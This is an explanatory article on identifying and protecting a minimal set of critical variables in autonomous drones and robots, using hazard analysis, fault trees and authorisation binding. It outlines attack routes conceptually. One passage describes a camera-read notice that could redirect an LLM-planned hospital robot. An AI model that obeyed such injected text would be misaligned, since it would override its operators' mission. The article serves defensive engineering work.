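# Choosing a minimal set of critical variables to protect in AI-controlled drones, robots and vehicles

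## What are critical variables, and why look for a small set?

An autonomous drone, robot or road vehicle keeps thousands of values in memory. A state variable is a value that the system stores and updates as it runs, such as a position estimate, a flight mode, or the identifier of an object that a camera is tracking. Most state variables can be wrong for a while without harming anyone, but a few cannot. A critical variable is a state variable or stored setting whose wrong value can lead to a defined harm, such as a collision or a load released above a person.

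Protecting a variable takes resources, so defenders look for a small set of critical variables whose protection blocks the known ways of causing a given harm. No single standard prescribes how to find that set. Safety engineers trace harms back to their causes, software security researchers study how attackers alter memory, control theorists know how estimates go wrong, and machine-learning researchers know how classifiers go wrong. A defender has to combine knowledge from these fields, in some cases in new ways.

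### A drone that lowers a parcel

The running example is an invented delivery drone, but drone delivery itself is now ordinary. Customers of Amazon's drone service, Prime Air, confirm a delivery point in their yard or driveway. The drone hovers about 13 feet above it and checks that the area is clear of people, pets and vehicles before releasing the package. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* describes a drone that follows a predetermined flight plan, hovers at about 25 feet and lowers the package with a winch and tether. Zipline, which spent a decade flying blood and vaccines in Rwanda and Ghana, also uses a tether, according to Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America’s backyards*. Amazon says it delivers nearly 6,000 packages a day by drone, as Javed reported in November 2026 in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting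 fiber-optic cable*.

The example drone flies a planned route to a customer's garden, hovers, lowers one parcel on a tether and flies home. Four of its variables are candidates for protection. The first is its position estimate. The second is a signed release authorisation, a message from the operator that permits the winch to run for this parcel at this place. The digital signature lets the drone verify who sent the message and that nobody has changed it. The third is the classification "area clear of people", a yes or no from the vision software. The fourth is a mission record with three fields: the current mode (transit, hover, lowering or return), the destination, and the boundary the drone must stay inside.

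### The control loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous robot's operation as a cycle of three stages, See, Think and Act, in which each action changes what the sensors pick up next. A finer division, with a separate step for permission, works better for finding critical variables. Each step leaves values in memory that the next step relies on.

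| Step | What the software does | What the delivery drone stores |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Copies raw measurements into memory | Satellite position fix, accelerations, camera images, distance to the ground |
| State estimate | Combines the readings into one account of where the machine is and how it moves | Position estimate, speed, tilt |
| Classification | Attaches a label to what the sensors pick up | "Area clear of people": yes or no |
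| Plan | Selects the next movement towards the goal | Mode, next waypoint, target height |
| Permission check | Tests whether the conditions for a restricted action hold | Release authorisation, result of the test |
| Actuator command | Converts the plan into signals for motors | Rotor speeds, winch command |

The documentation of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, defines two parts of this chain. An estimator combines one or more sensor inputs to compute the vehicle's state. A controller takes a setpoint (the desired value) and a measured or estimated value, and acts to bring the second to the first. A false estimate can therefore move the aircraft as effectively as a false destination. If the position estimate is ten metres east of the true position, the controller will fly the drone to a point ten metres west of the delivery point, while the estimate shows it directly above.

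In practice the steps run at the same time, at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for a quadrotor drone. Object detection on camera images runs about 30 times a second, a three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, the trajectory planner runs about 10 times a second, and the flight controller runs about 200 times a second, using motion measurements that may arrive 1,000 times a second. They therefore recommend treating the system as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are flows of information. The rates matter to a defender because one false plan steers about 20 control cycles before a new plan replaces it, and a false map entry can last half a second while faster components keep using it.

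*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, reports that all three share a modular architecture of perception, localization, prediction, planning and control, so a candidate found in one kind of machine usually has a counterpart in the others. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, by Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, reviews systems in which estimation, optimisation and even fallback decisions may run on remote servers, so some critical variables may not be on the vehicle at all. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards end-to-end models, which learn to map sensor data directly to actions. They argue that the functions of the loop survive in such a model, but the boundaries between them blur. A drone of that type might have no stored value for "area clear of people", in which case its designers would have to add one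 before anybody could protect it.

### Estimates, settings and flags

The values in the loop need different kinds of protection, mainly because they can be wrong in different ways. A continuous estimate, such as position or speed, always contains some error, so a check on it needs a threshold based on how much error the task tolerates.

Stored settings change rarely and are often in place before take-off. They include the drone's destination, its flight boundary and its controller's gains, which are numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to an error. In *Security of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Petnga and Xu describe what happens when an attacker alters the stored gains. The controller uses the corrupted numbers to track its path and sends unsuitable commands to the actuators, which impairs the aircraft's motion. A search for critical variables that covered only positions and targets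 would miss the gains.

A decision flag permits, forbids or directs an action and has only a few discrete values, so it cannot be slightly wrong. Examples are the release authorisation, the "area clear" label and the mode. Amazon's *a drone program taking flight* names stereo vision, which infers depth from more than one camera view, as the method for deciding whether the ground around a delivery point is clear. This method reduces many thousands of pixels to a single yes or no, which the winch acts on.

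### The world and its record

All of this assumes that a quantity in the world is distinct from its record in the machine. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, make this distinction precise with what engineers now call the four-variable model. Monitored quantities, *m*, are those the system should measure, and controlled quantities, *c*, are those it should influence. Inputs, *i*, are the contents of the computer's input registers, and outputs, *o*, are the contents of its output registers. All four are functions of time. The monitored and controlled quantities belong to the environment but need not be physical, since Parnas and Madey include administrative information and "even the wishes of a human user". An operator's decision to allow a release is therefore a monitored quantity, and the authorisation in the drone's memory is a record of it.

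Five relations connect the variables. IN holds between the world and the readings it can produce, and it is a relation instead of a function because sensors are imprecise: one true height is compatible with many readings. SOF describes which outputs the software may produce from given inputs, and OUT which physical effects those outputs can have. NAT captures what nature and existing equipment allow. REQ is the requirement, that is, the behaviour that the designers consider permissible. Software is acceptable if, for all *m*, *i*, *o* and *c*,

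IN(*m*, *i*) ∧ SOF(*i*, *o*) ∧ OUT(*o*, *c*) ∧ NAT(*m*, *c*) ⇒ REQ(*m*, *c*).

Under this formula, the software must meet the requirement as long as the sensors, the actuators and the environment behave as described. The formula is an implication, and an implication with a false premise is true, so if a sensor breaks and IN no longer holds, any behaviour of the software counts as acceptable. Parnas and Madey accept this and suggest additional "fail-soft" specifications for broken devices, with weaker premises and weaker requirements. They were writing about faults, but an attacker who falsifies a sensor can also make IN false, so that the formula no longer constrains the software.

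The model stops at the input and output registers, but a position estimate is neither an input nor an output; it is stored inside SOF. Pairing each stored variable *v* with the quantity *w* in the world that it should represent extends the distinction to these internal variables. Integrity and accuracy are then distinct properties. A variable has integrity if it holds the value that legitimate code last wrote to it. It has accuracy if *v* matches *w*, exactly for a flag and within some tolerance, |*v* − *w*| ≤ ε, for a continuous estimate.

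A variable can have integrity and still be wrong, and aircraft have crashed as a result. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes two Prime Air drones that cut power to their propellers in mid-air within four minutes of each other, one at 217 feet and the other at 183. Faulty readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had led the software to treat the aircraft as landed, after an update made the sensors more susceptible to rain. In a similar accident in June 2019, excessive vibration triggered the ground-sensing system of an unmanned passenger-aircraft prototype while it was still in the air, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The autopilot went into "ground" mode and commanded a reduction in rotor speed. Neither account involves an attacker. Legitimate code wrote the false value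 each time, so a guard that checked only what had written it would not have detected the error.

### Data-only attacks and attack routes

Integrity fails when something other than legitimate code changes a value. In a data-only attack, an attacker changes stored values while the program's code and its order of execution stay legitimate. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a security evaluation of a processor design with built-in memory protection, gives the example of a single variable that records whether a user has passed an authentication check. If an attacker sets it to "true", the program skips the check. Control-flow integrity, a common defence that verifies that a program jumps only to permitted places, does not detect the change because every jump is permitted.

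Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, reviews two decades of such attacks on ordinary computers and lists four kinds of data they corrupt: configuration, user identity, already validated user input, and the values a program uses to make decisions. These categories also fit the drone fairly well. Its flight boundary is configuration, the operator's credentials are identity data, the destination is validated input, and the release authorisation is a decision value.

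An attack route is a path from an attacker's point of access to a defined harm, through the variables changed along the way. *ARMOR* (2025), a paper on flight control under attack, describes how a route that begins outside the computer generally runs. A sensor bias passes through the feedback loop into the state estimate, then into the actuator signals, and ends in a collision or a crash. Petnga and Xu's altered gains form a route that begins in memory. Research groups tend to study one kind or the other. The attacker in *ARMOR* can disturb sensors but cannot touch the onboard software. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026), which covers restoring robotic vehicles after memory corruption, excludes sensor spoofing and data-only attacks. A defender of a real drone cannot choose between the two kinds of route and needs one list that covers both.

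Describing routes by variables keeps that list manageable. Petnga and Xu write that there is "almost no end to the list of possible attacks" on drones. But many techniques produce the same false position estimate, so they can share an entry when the goal is to choose what to protect.

### Covering sets, minimal and minimum

A covering set is a set of protected variables that includes, for every listed attack route, at least one variable whose protection stops that route. Let *R* be the list of routes, and for each route *r* let *V*(*r*) be the variables whose protection would stop it. A set *S* covers *R* if *S* ∩ *V*(*r*) is non-empty for every *r* in *R*. Whether a variable belongs in *V*(*r*) depends on the kind of protection. For example, a mechanism that preserves the integrity of the position estimate does nothing against a false satellite signal, so the estimate belongs in *V*(*r*)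 for that route only if its protection includes a test of accuracy. A residual route is one that still leads to harm after the chosen variables are protected.

A covering set is minimal if dropping any member would lose coverage, and minimum if no other covering set is smaller or takes fewer resources to protect. For example, suppose there are three routes, and protecting A or B stops the first, A or C the second, and A or D the third. The set {B, C, D} covers all three and is minimal, because dropping any member reopens a route. It isn't the smallest, because {A} alone also covers all three. But if protecting A takes five units of resources and protecting each of the others takes one, {B, C, D} needs the fewest resources, at three units. An engineer who removes unnecessary variables one at a time until no more can be removed will get a minimal set, but not necessarily a minimum one.

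### Why not protect everything?

The most visible drawback of protecting variables is the processor time it takes. A flight controller that runs 200 times a second has five milliseconds for each cycle, and any check inside the loop uses part of that time. Chong cites an average slowdown of 116% for one software system that enforces complete memory safety, and gives incompatibility with existing software or hardware as another reason such defences are rarely used outside the laboratory. Protection also needs memory to store copies, signatures or histories for comparison. Before a variable can be guarded, someone has to work out which parts of the program may legitimately write to it, and Salehi and Pattabiraman estimate that the firmware of a robotic vehicle has a few thousand functions.

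False alarms are an underrated reason to keep the set small. Suppose that each check raises a false alarm once in 100,000 flights, independently of the rest (an invented rate, and an optimistic one for checks that compare noisy sensors). With *n* checks, the chance of at least one false alarm on a flight is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*, which is about 0.02% for 20 checks and nearly 5% for 5,000. At 6,000 deliveries a day, with one parcel per flight, 20 checks would cause a false alarm on roughly one flight a day, and 5,000 checks on almost 300. Salehi and Pattabiraman point out that existing defences tend to terminate the program or halt execution when an alarm sounds, and that halting a vehicle in mid-operation can make it crash.

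A small set of critical variables also makes the protection mechanism easier to check. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that their detection mechanism works and that their own components and the privileged software are trustworthy. Every defence needs some assumption like this, and people can examine the trusted code more closely when there is less of it. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) judge autonomous systems to be more complex than any for which engineers have established assurance practices. Nobody can inspect a whole system of that kind as thoroughly as a component that guards a few values.

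The case for a small set has weak points. Hardware that enforces memory safety everywhere, as CHERI aims to do, could greatly reduce the overhead of broad integrity protection, although it would not have stopped the two Prime Air drones from relying on bad lidar readings. An attacker who learns which variables are protected will target the others. A small set may also require protecting many more values than it lists, because a protected value is only as reliable as the values that feed it. The dependency closure of a set contains its members, everything that can influence them, everything that can influence those additions, and so on until nothing new appears. For a position estimate, the closure includes sensor readings, calibration settings and the estimator's internal state. A list of four variables may therefore represent several hundred values in memory.

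So the defender of any such machine has to work out which variables matter, given the harms to prevent, and whether the chosen ones cover the attack routes open to a realistic attacker. A list of important variables may still miss an attack route that avoids all of them, and coverage can be checked only for the routes that somebody thought to list. Topcu and colleagues make the general point that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes its model of faults and threats. For example, a covering set calculated for an attacker at the radio link is not guaranteed to cover the routes open to one with access to the maintenance port.

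## How are critical variables derived from the harms to be prevented?

A variable is critical only in relation to some harm, so a defender can start from the harms and work back to the variables. Chattopadhyay and Lam (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle*, recommend this approach for road vehicles. They argue that a vehicle's security needs should follow from its safety objectives, and that generic studies of attacks on sensors, networks and controllers tend to ignore what a particular vehicle has to protect. Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, similarly advise drone operators to identify the assets and interests to protect, then the parties who threaten them, then the possible damage.

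System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that originated at MIT, is the most direct method for tracing a harm to a stored value. It treats an accident as a loss of control over a system's behaviour, whether or not any part has broken.

### From a loss to an unsafe command

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide the analysis into four steps. An analyst first names the losses that nobody is willing to accept. For the delivery drone, these could be injury to a person (L-1) and damage to property (L-2). The same step identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment and that the designers can prevent. Three are enough here:

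- H-1: The hanging parcel comes too close to a person (L-1).
- H-2: The drone or its tether touches an obstacle (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: The drone delivers to a place, or at a time, that the operator has not permitted (L-1, L-2).

"Camera failure" does not belong on this list because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas leave causes out at this stage because an analyst who starts with causes can easily overlook the less obvious ones. They also advise against listing more than about seven to ten hazards.

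Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram showing where each command comes from, where it goes and what feedback returns. The operator sends an authorisation to the flight software, the flight software commands the winch and the motors, and the sensors report the results. Each controller has a process model, an internal representation of the thing it controls and the surroundings. In software, this model is usually stored as variables in memory, which is how STPA gets from harms to state variables.

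The third step looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it; gives it when it should not; gives it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete". Each entry must state the context that makes the action unsafe, since engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. The context must be a fact about the world, such as a person standing below while the software lowers a parcel. The software wrongly registering the area as clear does not count, because that error is a cause of the unsafe action and belongs to the fourth step.

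### A context table for "lower parcel"

*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas's MIT thesis, gives the third step a formal structure. An unsafe control action has a source, a type, a command and a context, which is a combination of variable values. The analyst takes the variables from the wording of the hazards, lists the combinations of their values in a table and marks the hazardous ones. Whether a command is hazardous can depend on the combination. For example, opening the doors of a train stopped away from a platform is hazardous in normal service but correct in an emergency.

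A program can generate the combinations, and engineers then strike out the harmless ones. The program can also search for contexts in which giving a command and withholding it would both be hazardous. Any such context means the design has a conflict that no software setting can resolve.

For the drone's "lower parcel" command, H-1 supplies the variable "nobody below", and H-3 supplies "over the delivery point" and "operator permits release". H-2 supplies "hovering", because the tether of a moving drone can swing into an obstacle. Four yes-or-no variables give 2⁴ = 16 contexts, which fit into five rows:

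| Hovering? | Nobody below? | Over the delivery point? | Operator permits release? | Is lowering hazardous? | Contexts in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Either | Yes (H-2) | 8 |
| Yes | No | Either | Either | Yes (H-1) | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Either | Yes (H-3) | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (H-3) | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |

The critical variables are the values in memory that represent the real-world conditions in the columns. "Hovering" corresponds to the estimates of speed and tilt, and "nobody below" to the "area clear" label. "Over the delivery point" corresponds to two variables, the position estimate and the destination, because the software compares them and an error in either can make the result wrong. "Operator permits release" corresponds to the signed authorisation, including the parcel, place and time for which it is valid.

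The table also shows which wrong value is dangerous. For these hazards it is a false "yes", which can injure somebody; a false "no" only sends the parcel home. If the drone carried blood for a transfusion, a failed delivery would itself be a loss, so a false "no" would be critical too.

Timing adds more variables. A person can walk into the garden after the camera has checked it, so the age of the "area clear" label is critical. If the winch stops too soon, the drone may fly off with a parcel hanging at head height, so the length of tether paid out and the record of whether the parcel has reached the ground are also critical.

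Two fields of the drone's mission record, the mode and the flight boundary, have not appeared yet. The mode is a value inside the software, not a condition of the world, so no hazard description includes it. The flight boundary limits where the drone may fly, so it would appear in a table for the command "fly to waypoint".

### Why a belief becomes false

In the fourth step, the analyst works back from each unsafe action to the scenarios that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas list a failed controller, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, and a process model that does not match reality. The process model can be wrong because feedback is incorrect, misinterpreted, late or missing from the design. In their example, an aircraft's measured wheel speed may briefly reach zero during anti-skid operation, so the automatic brake controller registers the aircraft as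 stopped and does not brake. The two Prime Air drones that registered as landed in mid-air also had a process-model flaw, but in their case the lidar readings were wrong.

At this point the analysis includes the mode. If the software runs the winch only in "lowering" mode, a false mode value can lead to a wrong command or a missing one. The analysis also includes controller gains, since Leveson and Thomas count them as beliefs about how the vehicle responds. An analyst who includes gains for this reason would find the altered gains that Petnga and Xu describe, but one who looked only at the context table would miss them.

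The security variant, STPA-Sec, changes little. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) shift attention from the threat to the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state. The analyst still identifies losses, hazards, a control structure and unsafe actions, and adds deliberate causes when writing scenarios. In the handbook's version, the analyst also asks whether and how an adversary could introduce the flaw.

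Accidents and attacks can share a context table, because lowering a parcel above a person is hazardous whether rain, a poor classifier or an attacker made the "area clear" label false. This helps a defender who needs one list of variables. However, the table doesn't cover an attacker's reach or intentions. *UniSTPA* (2025), a framework for analysing self-driving software, mentions several attempts to add this information. In one, Liu and colleagues combined a related method with STRIDE, Microsoft's classification of threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

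### Three other ways to work back from a harm

Other methods also start from harms, but they take in different information and return results in different forms.

| Method | What it takes in | What it yields | Where variables appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA and STPA-Sec | Losses, hazards, control structure | Unsafe actions, constraints and loss scenarios | In contexts and process models |
| Fault tree | One harmful event and knowledge of the design | Combinations of events that cause it | As events such as "label is false" |
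| ISO/SAE 21434 | A vehicle function, its components and its surroundings | Rated threats, attack paths and cybersecurity goals | As assets, if the analyst lists them |
| Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering | An organisation's essential functions and worst outcomes | Attack scenarios and engineered protections | As things an attacker must know or change |

A fault tree splits a harmful event into its causes through AND and OR gates. It is useful where a variable has a backup, which the context table does not show. Suppose that the drone also has a thermal camera and that the winch runs only if both cameras' labels read "clear". Let *C* be a false label from the ordinary camera, *T* a false label from the thermal camera, and *W* a winch command altered after the check. With a person below, the parcel comes down on them if

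*W* ∨ (*C* ∧ *T*).

A cut set is a set of events that together cause the harm, and it is minimal if no event can be left out. The minimal cut sets here are {*W*} and {*C*, *T*}, so one altered command is enough to cause the harm, while a single false label is not. The defender has to block at least one event in each minimal cut set, so choosing the variables is a covering problem that a program can solve.

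Suppose that both detectors use the drone's height estimate to decide which part of the image to search. A large enough error in that estimate, *E*, would make both search the wrong patch of ground. The expression becomes *W* ∨ *E* ∨ (*C* ∧ *T*), which adds {*E*} as a single-member minimal cut set. The tree includes *E* only if the analyst knows that the detectors share the estimate.

Attackers can also invalidate the usual fault-tree calculation, which multiplies the probabilities of independent errors. If each label were false once in 1,000 deliveries and the errors were independent, both would be false once in a million. But an intruder who can alter one label can perhaps alter the other by the same means, so the relevant probability is that of the intrusion. Software is also hard to represent in a fault tree, because a program that correctly follows a flawed rule has not failed in the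 way that a valve fails, and analysts often leave it as a single box marked "software failure". Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more broadly that fault trees and other tools of their generation rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, starts with an "item", one or more components that implement a vehicle function. Analysts list the item's assets and, for each one, the properties worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. A damage scenario describes the harm to road users if the asset loses one of these properties, and a threat scenario describes what could cause that loss. Analysts then rate the impact from negligible to severe in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), and rate how feasible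 each attack path is.

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through the standard's example of a headlamp that dips automatically for oncoming cars. One asset is the message that requests light. If it loses integrity, the lamp may go out at night and the car may hit a tree. Another asset is the information that a car is approaching. If it loses availability, the lamp may stay on low beam.

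These two entries leave out inaccurate messages, which matter for critical variables. If the camera software wrongly reports an empty road, its message arrives on time and unaltered, so it has integrity and availability, but the lamp stays on high beam and may dazzle the oncoming driver. The assets in the example are also messages between control units, and a value stored inside one unit appears only if somebody lists it. As Marques and colleagues note, the standard prescribes a workflow but no method for finding attack paths, so two teams could follow it and produce different lists.

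The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering for critical infrastructure such as power grids. Analysts using it assume that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. They rank the worst consequences, map the systems and information each one depends on, and plan the attack as an adversary would. They then look for protections, preferably physical ones that work whatever the software does.

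On the drone, this could remove a variable from the critical list. A hook that opens only when no weight hangs from it cannot drop a parcel from a height, even if the software falsely records that the parcel has reached the ground. That record would no longer be critical for preventing this harm, although it might still matter for the command to fly away. STPA can lead to the same hook, since its constraints do not dictate a solution, but Idaho's method has a separate phase for finding such protections.

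### Which method finds more?

Supporters of STPA commonly claim that it finds all the causes of hazards that classical techniques identify, and more. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis of a medical robot, repeats this claim. STPA's developers report that on systems with existing analyses, including a missile defence system, it found the known hazardous scenarios and others involving software and human error. These results are encouraging, but the developers were judging their own method, and a later analysis can build on an earlier one.

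Thomas (2020) compared STPA, fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP on a single industrial cooling system. FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects, while HAZOP uses guide words to help a team think of deviations from intended behaviour. Thomas warns that he selected the STPA results to show the key differences between the methods, so his slides illustrate those differences but cannot be used to establish how much each method misses.

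*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) also cites vehicle studies, including one that compares fault trees and STPA on brake-by-wire and another that compares HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and a fourth method on automatic emergency brakes. Counts of findings need careful interpretation because one analyst may record as a single scenario what another splits into five. A better measure for choosing variables would be how many known critical variables each method missed when separate teams analysed the same machine.

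*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) compares DefenseWeaver, a tool that generates and assesses attack paths for vehicles, with human experts doing the same kind of threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The tool took 0.43 minutes on average and the experts took 36.12, about 84 times as long. The tool's average ratings were higher for novelty (2.73 to 1.33), level of detail (3.88 to 2.74) and fit with the vehicle's configuration (3.71 to 2.58). The ratings were close for logical soundness (3.62 to 3.43) and avoiding redundancy (3.67 to 3.70). None of these ratings measures how many real attack paths the tool or the experts missed. DefenseWeaver's users also have to supply the threat scenarios, so the analysis still depends on people to list the threats.

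*A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that STPA identifies up to a few thousand requirements for a complex system, such as helicopter operation or the surroundings and services of an autonomous vehicle, and that engineers lack frameworks for ranking them. Many requirements refer to the same variables, so the list of variables is shorter. For example, the drone's 15 hazardous contexts use only four conditions.

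The automotive method can stay smaller if analysts divide the system less finely. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which applies it to energy storage, started with seven functions and 11 assets and identified 37 threats and 24 cybersecurity goals. It left 11 goals for future work, and 11 of the remaining 13 yielded rules for controlling network access. It did not rate the feasibility of attacks, because that would have required site-specific data, so it treated every threat according to its impact. A defender who does the same avoids underrating an unfamiliar attack but ends up with a longer list.

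### Harms nobody listed and values nobody named

Working back from harms identifies critical variables by their meaning, so an analyst can recognise that "area clear" is critical before anybody has written the vision software, and can explain why to an operator or a regulator. If the drone uses an end-to-end model with no such value, the context table shows that the designers have to add it.

But the result can only be as complete as the list of harms. Sheh and colleagues note that an attacker may want a drone only as the least protected way into an organisation's network. Neither L-1 nor L-2 covers that, so the drone's network credentials would not appear in the analysis. As a partial remedy within STPA, Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to check for a missing hazard when they notice an important unsafe action that leads to none of the listed ones. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas,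 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Both methods help a team notice omissions, but neither can prove that there are none.

A longer list of harms would not reveal values that exist only inside the code. Leveson and Thomas intend the control structure to show functions and information, not their implementation. For example, the drone's software might test all four conditions in the context table and store the combined answer in a variable called `release_ok`, which the winch code reads a moment later. An attacker who changed `release_ok` could start the winch even if the position estimate, the label and the authorisation were all correct and well protected. That variable does not appear in the hazards or the table. STPA includes examining how a command could go wrong between the decision and the winch, so an analyst might suspect that something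 like `release_ok` exists, but would need access to the program to find it.

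## What do targeting, authorisation and classification flags need that other variables do not?

The checks that suit a position estimate are mostly useless for a decision flag such as `release_ok`, partly because a flag takes effect so quickly. A false position estimate endangers nobody until the controller has flown the drone to the wrong place. At two metres per second, the drone takes five seconds to fly ten metres off course, and other sensors can detect the movement in that time. But if the winch code reads `release_ok` 200 times a second, a false "yes" starts the parcel moving within five milliseconds.

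Physics also gives no expected value for most flags. A monitor can predict the drone's next position from its last position and velocity,

*x̂*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)Δ*t*,

and raise an alarm if the new estimate is too far from the prediction. No equation of motion predicts whether an operator will permit a release. "Yes" and "no" are equally consistent with every position, speed and battery level.

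Software can check some flags against sensor data. A mode of "hover" conflicts with a speed of 12 metres per second, and a second camera can be used to test the label "area clear". But an authorisation records a person's decision, so the software can confirm it only from evidence of who made the decision, when, and for which action. Binding means attaching these details to the flag so that the software cannot accept the flag without them.

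### What each flag means and who may set it

A targeting flag marks one object or place to act on. An authorisation flag records permission to act. A classification flag records the result of the perception software's analysis of a scene. On the delivery drone, the three flags have different requirements.

| | Targeting: "this is the delivery point" | Authorisation: "release permitted" | Classification: "area clear" |
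|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The ground below is the place in the order | The operator allows this release | The software found nobody in the area when the camera took the image |
| Who may set it | The operator chooses the place; the software reports a match | The operator, or a supervisor in exceptional cases | The vision software |
| When it expires | When the order changes or the drone moves away | At a fixed time, after one use, or when the operator withdraws it | Within seconds |
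| Binding | Order, coordinates, drone | Parcel, place, time window, drone, version of the order | Image, patch of ground, time, drone |

The targeting flag is safer as two variables because two sources legitimately write to it. Only the operator should be able to set the destination, and only the navigation software should be able to report that the drone has reached it. If one variable served both purposes, a navigation fault could change the destination the operator set.

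*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies this kind of separation to robots that take plans from a large language model. In its example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The notice might be genuine, outdated or malicious. The design gives every value a provenance label that records where it entered the system, and gives every field a list of permitted sources. Text from a camera can inform the planner, but changing the destination requires a newly signed mission. The label only lets the software reject a value from a source that is not permitted to set that field, and does not show whether the value is true.

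A classification flag expires fastest because people move. Suppose the camera finds nobody within *r* metres of the spot where the parcel will land, and people move at up to *v* metres per second. Anyone farther away needs at least *r*/*v* seconds to reach the spot. With *r* = 6 and a child running at 4 metres per second, the flag is valid for 1.5 seconds. Lowering a parcel from 25 feet at one metre per second takes more than seven seconds, so the software has to renew the flag throughout the descent, not just check once before the winch starts, and stop the winch if a renewal fails.

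Tying a flag to its context has been proposed before. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, proposed that an autonomous weapon generate a "codified key" whenever it senses a target, even one it has sensed before. The key would contain the weapon's identity, the target's identity and classification, and a time-stamp. These fields resemble the bindings in the table, but the weapon generates the key from its own sensor data. The key could show which observation led to an action but not whether a person had approved the action, and any classification error would be copied into the key.

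### When the target changes after approval

A valid authorisation can become dangerous without anybody altering it. Suppose the operator approves a release at 12 Mill Lane at 14:00. At 14:02 the destination in the mission record changes to 21 Mill Lane, because of a customer's correction, a software fault or an intruder. The authorisation is unchanged, so its digital signature still verifies. If it contains only the words "release permitted", the drone will fly to number 21 and lower the parcel there.

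The remedy is to include the context in the signed message and compare it with the drone's situation at the moment of release. For an authorisation *A*, the winch should run only if

Verify(*A*) ∧ drone = *A*.drone ∧ parcel = *A*.parcel ∧ |*x* − *A*.place| ≤ *d* ∧ *t* ≤ *A*.expiry ∧ version = *A*.version ∧ ¬used(*A*),

and only if a fresh "area clear" label exists as well. Here *x* is the position estimate, *t* is the current time and *d* is the permitted distance from the approved place. At number 21 the distance test fails. Chepuri and Srivastava handle legitimate changes in a similar way: a new destination creates a new version of the mission with a fresh signature, and the old version becomes invalid. They also tie each approval to one version and one action, so that a supervisor who lets a robot into one restricted room has not opened all of them.

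If the position estimate is often two metres out, setting the distance limit *d* to one metre will reject many legitimate deliveries, while a limit of 20 metres might include the neighbour's garden.

The target can also change while every field in the authorisation still matches, for example if somebody walks into the garden at number 12. Only the expiry of the "area clear" label protects against that.

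A subtler problem arises when the target moves. Suppose the drone delivers to a cart, which the vision software tracks as object 7. If the software loses the cart behind a tree and then gives the number 7 to a different cart, an authorisation for "object 7" now permits a release over the wrong cart. To prevent this, designers can make the system cancel the authorisation whenever tracking breaks, or tie the authorisation to a feature of the cart itself, such as a code on its side.

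Each comparison used to bind an authorisation relies on further variables. The expiry test needs a correct clock, because an expired authorisation would pass if the clock were behind. The rule against reuse needs a lasting record of used authorisations. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that if a crash restores this record to an earlier state, an old mission may become valid again. The signature test needs the operator's public key, which the drone stores, and anyone who could replace that key could sign their own authorisations. The place test needs an accurate position. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that their check may approve an action in the wrong room if the robot's localisation is wrong. A well-bound authorisation therefore adds at least a clock, a usage record, a key and a machine identity to the list of critical variables.

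In return, `release_ok` may become unnecessary. If the winch code evaluates the whole condition each time it runs, there is no stored result to alter. However, this could take too long, because signature checks are slow compared with simple comparisons. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest verifying the signature once per mission and keeping the verified mission in protected memory, so that one check serves every action. The software would then rely on a stored result again, so protecting that memory is essential.

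### Rules from weapon and spacecraft software

Munitions engineers have worked with flags like these for decades. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), first published in 1999, lists "Checks and Flags" and "Bit Combinations" among its safety interlocks. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) includes "Critical Variable Identification" among its generic design requirements, with separate entries for "Flags and Variables", "Two Person Rule" and "Hazardous Function Initiation". Identifying critical variables is therefore an established part of weapon-software safety, but these entries concern safety in general and don't address how to choose the smallest set of variables to protect against an attacker.

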